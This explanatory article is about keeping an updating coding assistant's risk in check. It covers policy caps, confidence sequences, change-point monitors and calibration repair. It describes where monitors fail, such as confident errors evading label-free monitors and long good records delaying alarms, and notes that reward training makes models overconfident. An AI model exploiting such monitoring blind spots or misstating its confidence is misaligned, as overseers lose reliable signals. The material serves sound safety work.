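The new version is four times as likely as the trusted one to write its own code. Capping this ratio at 2 cuts the probability of own code from 40% to 20% and leaves the library at 60%. These add up to 80%, so rescaling them to total 100% gives 25% for own code and 75% for the library. At run time, CodeBot accepts every draft that uses the library and half of those with its own code, so it needs 1.25 drafts per answer on average.

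The developer wouldn't know the 20% figure in advance and would have to estimate the risk from the trusted version's answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such answers contain CodeBot's own code, and 20 of those 100 are insecure. With a cap of 2, CodeBot would write its own code 2.5 times as often as the trusted version did, so each of the 100 answers gets a weight of 2.5. The estimated risk is 5%, but adding an imaginary insecure answer raises it to 5.2%, so calibration lowers the cap to about 1.88, and CodeBot writes its own code about 24% of the time.

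In this example a higher cap always means more risk, but that isn't true in general. Ordinary conformal risk control relies on the loss moving in only one direction as the threshold changes. Prinster and colleagues drop that requirement by searching from the trusted end and stopping at the first cap that fails, even if some higher cap would pass. Their guarantee is slightly weaker as a result:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

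where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration example is replaced by another. If the limit is 5%, the largest loss is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the guarantee is 5.95%. It is an average over calibration sets and inputs, so it gives no assurance about any particular request. It also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

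### Tests on medical answers, data selection and sequence design

The medical experiment tested the new calibration method without a cap on behaviour. Prinster and colleagues split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. They wanted to keep the share of remaining claims that were false at or below a chosen target. This share can rise or fall as the filter gets stricter, because the filter also removes true claims. Their method met every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.

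They tested the cap on active learning, where a model chooses which data points to learn from next. They used three datasets, covering robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, and added an artificial rule about which points were allowed. The cap kept violations at the 20% limit while the model's predictions improved. In some cases the capped model predicted better than one that chose freely, perhaps because it wasted fewer choices on forbidden points.

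In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the test's rules. Versions with a limit were slightly better at finding good sequences, but only when the limit was above 60%, which allows most proposals to break the rules. Such a high limit may be acceptable when a bad proposal only wastes a test. These experiments give little evidence about how the method would perform with a 1% limit on serious harm.

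### What policy control needs

The trusted version must be safe on the requests users are making now. In the earlier table of invented figures, the release checkpoint's risk rose from 2% to 3% as requests changed, so it would no longer qualify as the trusted version for a limit of 2.5%. Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment, in which neither the mix of requests nor the consequences of an output change, and they acknowledge that a shift may require recalibration.

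The developer also needs the probability of each output under both versions, so it has to keep the trusted version available to score every draft. A company that controls the weights can do this, but a customer who receives only text usually can't.

Long outputs are also a problem because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the new version is 1% more likely to choose each token in a 500-token answer, it is about 145 times more likely to produce the whole answer. With a cap of 2, CodeBot would reject nearly every such draft, even if the code were good. The sequences in the design experiment had only 32 tokens.

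The cap also restricts useful changes as much as harmful ones. If CodeBot learns a better way to fix a bug, the trusted version will rarely have used it, so the likelihood ratio will be high and CodeBot will have to reject many of the improved answers. The developer could collect labelled data on the new behaviour and, after showing that a later version's risk is within the limit, adopt that version as the trusted one. Policy control is therefore easier to apply to a choice among a few actions, such as editing a file, running a command or asking the user first, than to whole programs.

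## Monitoring risk while the system runs and learns

A threshold or a cap on new behaviour relies on data that can go out of date, so CodeBot's developer also has to keep measuring risk in real use. Reviewers label 200 randomly chosen answers a week. They want to act as soon as the labels show a problem, so they will check the results often, which ordinary statistical tests don't account for.

### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

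Suppose that each day the reviewers compute an ordinary 95% confidence interval for CodeBot's risk from all the labels so far, and raise an alarm the first time the interval excludes the baseline. On any day chosen in advance, the interval has a 5% chance of missing the true risk, but the chance that it misses on at least one day is much higher. For medical trials that repeatedly test their growing data at the 5% level, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts the chance of a false positive at 14% after 5 equally spaced tests, 19% after 10, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. For a year of daily checks, the chance is between 37% and 53%.

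These chances rise more slowly than they would if every test used a fresh sample, because each day's interval uses nearly the same data as the previous day's. But they keep rising, and according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), someone who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually get one, even if nothing has changed.

The reviewers could divide the 5% among the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on simulated data, with a check after every 25 observations. When each check got half the share of the one before, the error margin did not shrink as data accumulated. When the shares fell more slowly, the margin shrank but was still larger than necessary. Dividing the 5% this way doesn't account for how much data the checks have in common.

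### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. Compare the two guarantees for an interval $C_t$ after $t$ answers:

$$\text{ordinary: for each } t,\ \Pr(R \in C_t) \ge 0.95; \qquad \text{sequence: } \Pr(R \in C_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 0.95.$$

With the second guarantee, reviewers can look after every answer and stop whenever they like. For losses between 0 and 1, a formula from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, gives the interval

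$$\hat R_t \pm 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t) + 0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}},$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the average loss so far and $\alpha$ is the allowed error, here 5%. The $\log\log(2t)$ term pays for the constant checking. To see why it is so small, divide time into stretches that each last twice as long as the one before, and give each stretch a share of the 5%. The first 10,000 answers then need only 14 shares, and the next 10,000 need just one or two more.

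After 10,000 answers, this formula gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a system with a risk of 2%. The formula allows for losses that vary as much as they could. CodeBot's losses vary much less because nearly all of them are 0, so bounds that use the observed variation are far tighter. Howard and colleagues' best intervals stayed less than twice as wide as ordinary ones across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. If that ratio held for CodeBot, its margin after 10,000 answers would be about half a point, compared with 0.27 points for an ordinary interval.

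The intervals can be narrower if monitoring has a fixed end point. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs intervals that are valid only between a chosen start and end. For checks between the 1,000th and the 10,000th answer, its simplest formula gives an interval roughly 45% wider than an ordinary one. The formula is accurate only for large samples, and 1,000 answers with 20 failures may not be large enough.

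Companies already use confidence sequences to compare versions of a product. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that Adobe released to its customers, who tend to watch their experiments as the data come in. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulations of survey experiments with no real effect and a check after every 10 respondents. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the rate for anytime-valid tests stayed below 5%.

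### Comparing the running risk with the baseline

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence in the alarm rule described earlier, which compares the baseline with the running risk. If $R_k$ is the risk at step $k$, the running risk after $t$ steps is

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k.$$

The alarm goes off the first time $L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$, where $L_t$ is the lower bound on the running risk, $U_0$ is the upper bound on the baseline and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Only $L_t$ has to come from a confidence sequence, because the developer updates it with every new batch of labels but computes $U_0$ once. The limit on false alarms holds even if the individual risks $R_k$ change at every step, as long as the developer chooses a confidence sequence that permits this. Some of the tightest ones assume that the risk stays constant.

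The monitor is designed to raise an alarm when a change is harmful, but not when it is harmless. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted images to a network that reads handwritten digits, and set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in its error rate. Of the distortions they tested, only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although that one would probably trouble people least. They also tried a method that looks for any departure from a stable stream of data. It reacted to slow, harmless drift much as it did to slow, harmful drift. That would be a serious drawback for CodeBot, because its developer wants it to change.

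### A model that changes at every step

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitor to test-time adaptation, in which a model in use updates its weights on each batch of inputs without knowing the right answers. One method, TENT, adjusts some of the weights to make the model more certain of its predictions. This often helps when the inputs have changed, but it can ruin the model.

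The extension itself is simple. Write $p_k$ for the version in use at step $k$ and $p_0$ for the release version. The monitor scores each answer with the loss of the version that gave it, and tests whether

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k) \le R_0(p_0) + \varepsilon.$$

The baseline stays with the release version, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Reviewers of CodeBot can therefore pool labels from thousands of checkpoints, even if each contributes only about six.

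### Monitoring without labels

Test-time adaptation usually takes place where nobody is labelling the outputs. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for error. For a classifier, uncertainty is 1 minus the probability that it gives to its chosen class. The monitor flags a prediction when its uncertainty $u_k$ is above a threshold $\lambda_k$. It then takes the share of flagged predictions and subtracts the share that, at baseline, were flagged but correct:

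$$\bar R_t \ge \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Pr(u_k > \lambda_k) - \Pr(u_0 > \lambda_0 \text{ and the prediction is correct}).$$

The monitor puts a confidence sequence around the right-hand side and uses it in place of $L_t$.

This inequality holds only if, averaged over all steps so far, the share of predictions that are flagged but correct does not exceed the baseline share plus the share that are wrong but not flagged. The invented figures below show what happens when the condition holds and when it fails. At baseline, 4% of predictions are flagged but correct, so the estimate is always the flagged share minus 4 percentage points.

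| | Flagged and wrong | Flagged but correct | Wrong but not flagged | True error rate | Estimated lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6% | 4% | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| Harder inputs | 20% | 5% | 3% | 23% | 21% |
| Confidently wrong | 3% | 2% | 20% | 23% | 1% |
| Hesitant but correct | 3% | 22% | 1% | 4% | 21% |

If the model becomes confidently wrong, the condition still holds, because unflagged errors count towards meeting it. The lower bound of 1% is then correct but too low to be useful, and the monitor misses a large rise in errors. The guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't protect against confident mistakes. If the model becomes hesitant but stays correct, the condition fails and the monitor may raise a false alarm.

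A fixed threshold would make matters worse, because TENT lowers a model's uncertainty whether or not its predictions improve. Schirmer and colleagues keep 1,000 labelled examples from before release and run every new version of the model on them. For each version, they choose the threshold with the highest F1 score for separating errors from correct predictions. This score falls when the monitor flags correct predictions or misses errors. Storing only 100 examples made little difference, apart from a slight delay when the inputs changed gradually.

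### How well label-free monitoring worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods on three image datasets. They allowed error rates to rise by five points and set the total chance of a false alarm at 20%.

- On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the monitor correctly stayed silent. When they added the most severe level of noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method. Each step was a batch of 32 images, so this took fewer than 800 images.
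- On school yearbook portraits, a model trained on pictures from 1930 to 1969 had to classify later ones. Errors exceeded the limit, and the monitor detected this for every method.
- On satellite images from later years than the training data, errors rose steadily but stayed within the limit. The monitor raised no alarm.

Treating uncertainty as if it were the error rate did much worse. It missed the problem on the yearbook portraits for every method and gave a false alarm on the ordinary photographs for one method.

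The condition held at most steps, with small violations early on for the satellite images. It failed throughout the severe-noise test when the model did not adapt. But checking the condition requires labels, so a developer without them can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

To test confident failure, Schirmer and colleagues made TENT learn far too fast, until the model put every image in the same class. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the collapse would trigger an alarm but the light noise in the images would not. The monitor caught the collapse shortly after it happened, probably because a collapsed model gets nearly all the stored examples wrong, so the best threshold for it flags nearly everything. This safeguard wouldn't help if a model became confidently wrong only on new kinds of input, because the model would still do well on the stored examples.

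Uncertainty also failed as a stand-in for error with methods that adapt only a network's last layer. The alarm did not go off even under severe noise until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a measure of how far each image was from a typical member of its class. A suitable stand-in therefore depends on how the system learns. Finding any stand-in for CodeBot would be hard, because a model can assign high probability to its next token while writing insecure code.

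### Adding a few true labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring avoids the untestable condition by requiring some true labels at every step. At each step, Zhang and colleagues combine a small labelled sample with a larger sample that only an automatic judge has scored. They estimate the current risk as

$$\hat R_t = \eta\,\tilde\ell_{\text{unlabelled}} + \big(\ell_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\tilde\ell_{\text{labelled}}\big),$$

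where $\ell$ is the average true loss, $\tilde\ell$ is the average loss according to the judge, and $\eta$ is the weight given to the judge. With $\eta = 1$, this is the correction for judge error that CodeBot's reviewers used when they measured the baseline. The judge's errors cancel out on average, whatever the weight, provided that the developer chooses the weight from earlier data. Zhang and colleagues reset it at each step by checking how well the judge had agreed with the true labels over the last 60 steps.

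The judge's scores reduce random variation, but they also widen the range of possible estimates from $[0, 1]$ to $[-\eta, 1+\eta]$. Confidence sequences have to allow for that wider range, so a poor judge can delay the alarm even though it can't bias the estimate.

In tests with one true label and 15 automatic ones per step, the combined monitor raised alarms modestly earlier than a monitor with only the true labels. On images with increasing noise, the running risk passed its limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor with only the true labels did so at about step 800. The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised none during the test. On the question-answering task described earlier, true labels alone gave an alarm at about step 530. Adding labels from the best judge, GPT-4.1, moved the alarm to step 450, and adding labels from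 the weakest judge moved it to step 509.

These monitors had a total false-alarm allowance of 25%. CodeBot's specification allows only 1% for each kind of harm, so its alarms would come later. In the question-answering test, the harder questions began at step 200, and even the best monitor took 250 steps to react. Much of that delay came from averaging in the 200 good steps at the start.

### How a good record hides a rise in risk

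Suppose a system fails 1% of the time for $N$ steps and then 5% of the time, and its limit is 2%. After $m$ steps at the higher rate, the running risk is

$$\frac{0.01N + 0.05m}{N+m}, \qquad\text{which exceeds } 0.02 \text{ when } m > \frac{N}{3}.$$

After 10,000 good steps, it takes 3,333 bad ones to lift the average above the limit. If the lower bound is 0.4 points below the average, the average has to reach 2.4% for the bound to reach the limit, which takes about 5,400 bad steps. After 100,000 good steps, it would take more than 33,000 bad ones even without an allowance for uncertainty.

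The problem is worse for CodeBot because its baseline is uncertain, so an alarm requires evidence of a risk above about 4%. If the risk is 2% for a year and then jumps to 5%, the average takes another two years to reach 4%. By then CodeBot will have gone through about 3,500 more checkpoints. If the same jump happened after four weeks, the delay would be eight weeks. Labelling more answers each week would narrow the error margin, but it would still take two weeks at 5% for every week at 2% to bring the average up to 4%.

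None of this contradicts the monitor's guarantee, which limits false alarms but not how long detection takes. Zhang and colleagues say that other methods track the risk at each moment, and that they want to detect persistent deterioration. A running average is reasonable for that purpose and for judging the total harm a system has done, but it is a poor way to find out whether today's checkpoint is safe.

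### Windows and restarts

The simplest remedy is to average only recent answers. In the example with a limit of 2%, the developer could divide the answers into separate windows of 1,000 and raise an alarm when a window reaches 36 failures. If the risk is exactly 2%, each window has less than a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which means fewer than one false alarm per million answers on average. If the risk is 5%, the first full window has about a 98% chance of reaching 36 failures.

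The window discards earlier evidence, though. If the risk rises only to 2.5%, each window has about a 2% chance of an alarm, so detection takes about 50,000 answers on average. A running average would cross the limit after 20,000 answers.

Restarting the running average also clears the old record. The developer could do this every month, but each of the 12 restarts would get only a twelfth of the year's false-alarm allowance. Restarting at every release makes sense for a model that changes twice a year, but not for CodeBot, because each of its checkpoints lasts only five hours and the six labels that arrive in that time are too few for a test.

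A more thorough approach is to start a new test at every step and keep all the old ones going. The alarm goes off when any of them detects a problem, so some test will always have started close to the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this method, which has a weaker guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm chance of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps. With $\delta$ at 5%, that could be as little as 20 steps, so the developer needs a much smaller $\delta$. The number of tests to update also keeps growing.

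### Change-point tests

Statisticians use change-point tests to detect when a stream of data starts to behave differently. They usually judge these tests by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. Accepting that a false alarm will eventually occur makes it possible to detect real changes quickly.

The classic example is CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a score $S_t$ that rises when the latest answer is more likely under the bad rate than under the acceptable one, and it never lets the score fall below zero:

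$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \log\frac{\Pr(\text{result } t \mid \text{bad rate})}{\Pr(\text{result } t \mid \text{acceptable rate})}\right).$$

With an acceptable rate of 2% and a bad rate of 5%, each failure adds 0.92 to the score and each success subtracts 0.031. The score cannot fall below zero, so even 10,000 good answers in a row do not build up a reserve that offsets later failures. An alarm threshold of 13.8 keeps the average time to a false alarm above a million answers. When the risk jumps to 5%, the score reaches that threshold after about 850 answers on average.

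CUSUM's weakness is that the developer has to specify the bad rate in advance. When the true rate is below about 3.3%, this version's score tends to fall, so a rise to 2.5% could go unnoticed for hundreds of thousands of answers. The table compares the methods when the rate rises after 10,000 answers at 1%, with a limit of 2%.

| Method | Answers needed after a rise to 5% | Answers needed after a rise to 2.5% |
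|---|---|---|
| Running average, with no allowance for uncertainty | 3,333 | 20,000 |
| Separate windows of 1,000 | usually 1,000 | about 50,000 |
| CUSUM set for a bad rate of 5% | about 850 | hundreds of thousands |

Newer methods need less advance knowledge. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes e-detectors, which Shin and colleagues developed in 2022. An e-detector combines many running measures of the evidence against the claim that the risk is still acceptable. It doesn't need an exact failure rate before or after the change, but the developer usually has to define which conditions count as normal and which as changed, as a monitor with a fixed limit already does.

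Shekhar and Ramdas' own method doesn't need even that. At each step it computes one confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest. If nothing has changed, both should contain the true risk. After a change, the forward sequence still reflects mostly old data while the backward one reflects recent data, and the method raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. If each sequence has error level $\alpha$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/(2\alpha)$.

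They also analyse a simpler version that uses only the forward sequence and raises an alarm when the latest interval no longer overlaps some earlier one. This version keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below $\alpha$, but its delay grows with the length of the good record, roughly as the square root of that length when the record is long. Adding the backward sequence gives up the lifetime guarantee but makes it possible to bound the average delay.

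The backward method has to recompute a sequence at every step, and in its basic form it reacts to improvements as well as harm. Its analysis also assumes a single abrupt change between two stable periods, but a system with 34 checkpoints a week may get worse a little at a time. If each change is too small to detect, the forward sequence's baseline for normal behaviour gradually shifts to include the deterioration, whereas a fixed limit stays where it was set.

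CodeBot's developer could therefore use a CUSUM test to catch large jumps and the running average to catch small, lasting rises, dividing the false-alarm allowance between them. At 200 labels a week, 850 answers take about four weeks. A million answers take nearly a century, so the developer could also lower the CUSUM threshold and accept a false alarm about every ten years. The test would then detect a jump to 5% sooner, after about 700 answers.

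### Labels that arrive late

All these delays are counted from when the labels arrive. A reviewer may need two weeks to confirm a security hole, and by then CodeBot will be 67 checkpoints further on. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that come late or in batches, so lateness alone doesn't make their monitor invalid, but the monitor always measures an older version of the system.

Late labels bias the risk estimate if the delay depends on the answer. Code that crashes brings a complaint within minutes, while a subtle security hole may stay hidden for months. If reviewers counted only the labels they had so far, failures that are found quickly would be overrepresented and the risk would look too high. Reviewers should pick the sample when CodeBot gives its answers and allow the same review time for each answer, such as four weeks. Any answer still unlabeled by then can count as harmless,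 which may delay an alarm but can't cause a false one. For a severe harm, where the developer must show that the risk is below a ceiling, an unlabeled answer should count as harmful.

An automatic judge can provide immediate scores, but the true labels available to correct it will come from earlier checkpoints. If an update has changed the judge's error rate, the correction will be out of date.

### Requests that depend on earlier answers

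CodeBot's answers also affect what people ask next. A user who gets help with an exploit may come back with a more dangerous request, and one who gets bad code may leave. Many statistical methods require the answers to be independent of one another, and this feedback makes them dependent.

Confidence sequences can handle this. Howard and colleagues' framework requires neither independence nor a constant average. It bounds the average of the answers' expected losses, with each expectation conditional on everything that happened before that answer. Schirmer and colleagues define risk in a similar way, because each version of an adapting model depends on earlier inputs. The CUSUM figures above assume independent answers with a fixed failure rate, so they aren't guaranteed to hold here.

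The bound describes only what actually happened. If careless users leave after bad experiences, the measured risk may fall even though CodeBot is no safer. If a less cautious CodeBot attracts people who want malware, the risk will rise partly because of who is asking. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, note that monitors of this kind detect when risk has passed a threshold but don't estimate where it comes from. Running the release checkpoint on the new requests, as described earlier, would only partly identify the source.

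## Keeping stated probabilities accurate

The monitors described so far count bad outputs, but people and software also act on a system's stated confidence. When it is high, a user may run a command without reading it, a filter may let an answer through, and a hand-over rule may not call in an expert. An update that makes the system overconfident can therefore increase harm even if the system makes no more mistakes.

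Suppose CodeBot states the chance that each piece of code it writes works. Code with a stated chance of at least 90% goes live without review, and programmers check the rest. Before an update, CodeBot gives 500 of 1,000 pieces a 95% chance and the other 500 a 70% chance, and both figures are accurate, so 25 faulty pieces skip review. After the update, it gives 800 of 1,000 pieces a 95% chance, but only 680 of them (85%) work, along with 145 of the other 200. The total number of working pieces is still 825, so a test that only counts working pieces shows no change, even though the number of faulty pieces that skip review has risen from 25 to 120.

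### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. To estimate it, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

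where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is their average confidence. After CodeBot's update, the gap is 10 points for 80% of the code and 2.5 points for the rest, so the ECE is 0.085.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

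Lower is better for both measures. The table adds two more invented versions of CodeBot.

| Version | Predictions for 1,000 pieces of code | Code that works | Faulty code that skips review | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 500 at 95% (95% work), 500 at 70% (70% work) | 82.5% | 25 | 0 | 0.129 |
| After the update | 800 at 95% (85% work), 200 at 70% (72.5% work) | 82.5% | 120 | 0.085 | 0.150 |
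| Same figure every time | 1,000 at 82.5% (82.5% work) | 82.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Accurate but overconfident | 1,000 at 99% (92% work) | 92% | 80 | 0.070 | 0.079 |

The version that always outputs 82.5% has a perfect ECE, but its figures can't help anyone decide which code to check. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists this among seven weaknesses of ECE. Another is that ECE can be very low for rare events even when the estimates are far off. If a system estimates a 0.1% chance of data loss and the real figure is 1%, the ECE is only 0.009, although the risk is ten times the estimate.

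ECE also depends on sample size. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its confidence evenly over ten bins, 200 answers would give an ECE of about 0.07 by chance, and 2,000 answers would give about 0.02. A developer who compared a weekly sample with a much larger baseline could mistake this difference for a decline in calibration. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If CodeBot is right 99% of the time when it says 91%, and 91% of the time when it says 99%, a bin with equal numbers of both shows no error. Other estimators avoid bins, but according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), none can reliably recover the true error without some assumption about the data.

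The Brier score does penalise the version that always says 82.5%. Its weakness is that it mixes calibration with accuracy. The overconfident version has by far the best score in the table because it makes fewer mistakes, yet it lets 80 faulty pieces skip review. Lane describes how to split the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

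Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the stated probabilities separate code that works from code that doesn't. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. CodeBot's update raised its Brier score by 0.021, of which 0.008 came from worse calibration and 0.013 from lost resolution. Correcting the stated probabilities can undo only the 0.008 increase from worse calibration.

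A developer can track the Brier score with the running-risk monitor described earlier, because each answer's score lies between 0 and 1. Schirmer and colleagues use the Brier score as one of their two losses and note that it reflects calibration as well as error.

### How further training changes confidence

Language models' probabilities are usually fairly accurate after initial training on text, but later training tends to make them less accurate, according to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly attributes this to benchmarks. Most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing, and developers who train for high scores end up rewarding confident guesses.

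*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked confidence and accuracy during reinforcement learning on maths problems. The average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved too, but not enough to justify the extra confidence. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. A model maximises such a reward by putting all its probability on one correct answer, and a wrong answer earns the same reward however confident the model was.

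The effect also depends on when the developer measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems in three ways, then tested whether each model's confidence before it started reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.59 for the original model, 0.64 after training to match a larger model's token probabilities, 0.53 after fine-tuning on worked solutions and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. At 0.32, the model is usually more confident about problems it will fail than about those it will solve, so a hand-over rule based on that confidence would send experts the wrong problems.

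Confidence in finished solutions gave the opposite result. When the model trained by reinforcement learning voted using only the tenth of its solutions with the highest confidence, its accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%, but the same filter made the other two trained models less accurate. These tests measure whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, not whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers still have reason to retest, after each update, the exact signal that a filter or hand-over rule uses, because another confidence signal from the same model may have changed in the opposite direction.

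### Shifting and rescaling the scores

The smallest repair leaves the model as it is and adjusts only the probabilities it reports. A classifier with two possible answers computes a raw score $z$ and converts it to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Platt scaling stretches and shifts the score first, and temperature scaling only divides it by a number $T$, the temperature:

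$$\text{Platt: } \sigma(az+b), \qquad \text{temperature: } \sigma(z/T).$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$, or $T$, to fit labelled examples that the model has not trained on. With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling divides all their scores by the same $T$. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident but doesn't change which answer scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

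For CodeBot, a temperature of 1.7 turns 95% into the correct 85%, but it also turns 70% into 62%, although 72.5% of that code works. Platt scaling has a second parameter and can fix both. With $a = 0.37$ and $b = 0.66$, the figures become 85% and 72.5%. No code then reaches the 90% cut-off, so programmers have to review all 1,000 pieces, up from 500 before the update. This makes the system safe again, but CodeBot still can't pick out the code that doesn't need checking, as it could before the update.

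Guo and colleagues tested these methods on image and text classifiers. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, matrix scaling, raised ECE to 25.5%. Matrix scaling has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, and the researchers had only 5,000 images to fit them.

### Over-updating on little data

Matrix scaling's failure is an extreme case of over-updating, which means changing a system more than the new data justify. The changes then fit chance patterns in the sample. A system that updates often is especially prone to this because each update may use only a few new labels.

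Suppose 20 of the 200 answers that CodeBot's reviewers label in a week have a stated confidence of 95%, and that this figure is accurate. There is about an 8% chance that three or more of the 20 fail. A developer who reset the figure to the observed success rate would then lower it to 85% or less and send all that code to review unnecessarily. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the true success rate is 85%, there is about an 18% chance that at most one of the 20 fails, and the developer would conclude that 95% was right.

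Pooling several weeks of labels reduces this noise, but those labels come from many checkpoints. A compromise is to start from the existing correction and adjust it gradually as new labels arrive.

### Recalibrating after every outcome

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, developed a method of this kind for models that predict disease. It resembles Platt scaling, but it keeps a probability distribution over the values of $a$ and $b$ instead of a single best estimate:

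1. The distribution starts out centred on the original correction. The narrower it is, the more evidence it takes to move it.
2. For each new patient, the method averages the predictions from all the plausible values of $a$ and $b$.
3. When the patient's outcome is known, the method updates the distribution by Bayes' theorem.

A second version, MarBLR, assumes that the right correction may itself change from time to time, so it gives old outcomes less influence.

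Feng and colleagues judge such methods by two kinds of regret. Type I regret is the average harm done by updating. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on patient $t$, it is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(\text{updated}) - \ell_t(\text{original})\big]\Big).$$

Over-updating increases Type I regret. Type II regret is how much worse the method does than the best series of corrections chosen in hindsight, and it grows when updates come too slowly. Feng and colleagues proved upper bounds on both that hold for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. For the basic version of the method, the bound on Type I regret shrinks towards zero as outcomes accumulate. A developer can also tighten this bound by starting with a narrower distribution, but the method then learns more slowly. In most tests, the researchers capped Type I regret at 5% of the original model's initial loss.

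In a simulation of 500 patients, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their risk of disease changed at several points. On a calibration index where 0 is perfect, the unchanged model averaged 0.91, the basic method 0.35 and MarBLR 0.30. Refitting an ordinary logistic regression to all the outcomes so far gave 0.40.

They also used records of 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020 to predict chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Diagnoses became less common over the period, so the original model's predictions were increasingly too high. Recalibration improved the index from 1.53 to 0.69 with the basic method and to 0.45 with MarBLR. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranked patients by risk, barely changed, going from 0.904 before recalibration to about 0.907 after.

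The method needs an unbiased record of outcomes, which a hand-over rule can easily distort. If programmers check only the code below CodeBot's cut-off, they won't learn how often the code above it fails, where overconfidence does the most damage. The labels must therefore come from a random sample of all answers.

### Retraining the model

Retraining can improve a model's ability to tell cases apart, which recalibration can't do. In the hospital study, a model that Feng and colleagues regularly refitted on all past admissions had an AUROC of 0.924 and a calibration index of 0.66 (lower is better), but nothing guaranteed that the next refit would perform well. Combining its predictions with the original model's through the Bayesian method kept the AUROC at 0.924 and lowered the calibration index to 0.43. If a refit performs badly, the method can shift weight back to the original model, although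 in simulations the combined predictions got worse for a while before they recovered.

Poor calibration in language models often comes from retraining, so developers have tried to reward accurate confidence during training. Ma and colleagues argue that one combined reward creates a conflict, because when a model is overconfident, changes that raise accuracy tend to worsen calibration. Their method has the model state its confidence after its reasoning, and applies one reward to the reasoning and another to the stated confidence. ECE on maths problems was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and accuracy was about as high as with ordinary reinforcement learning. The improvement may not last once users ask about other things, since *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier training methods of this type still leave models overconfident when the questions change.

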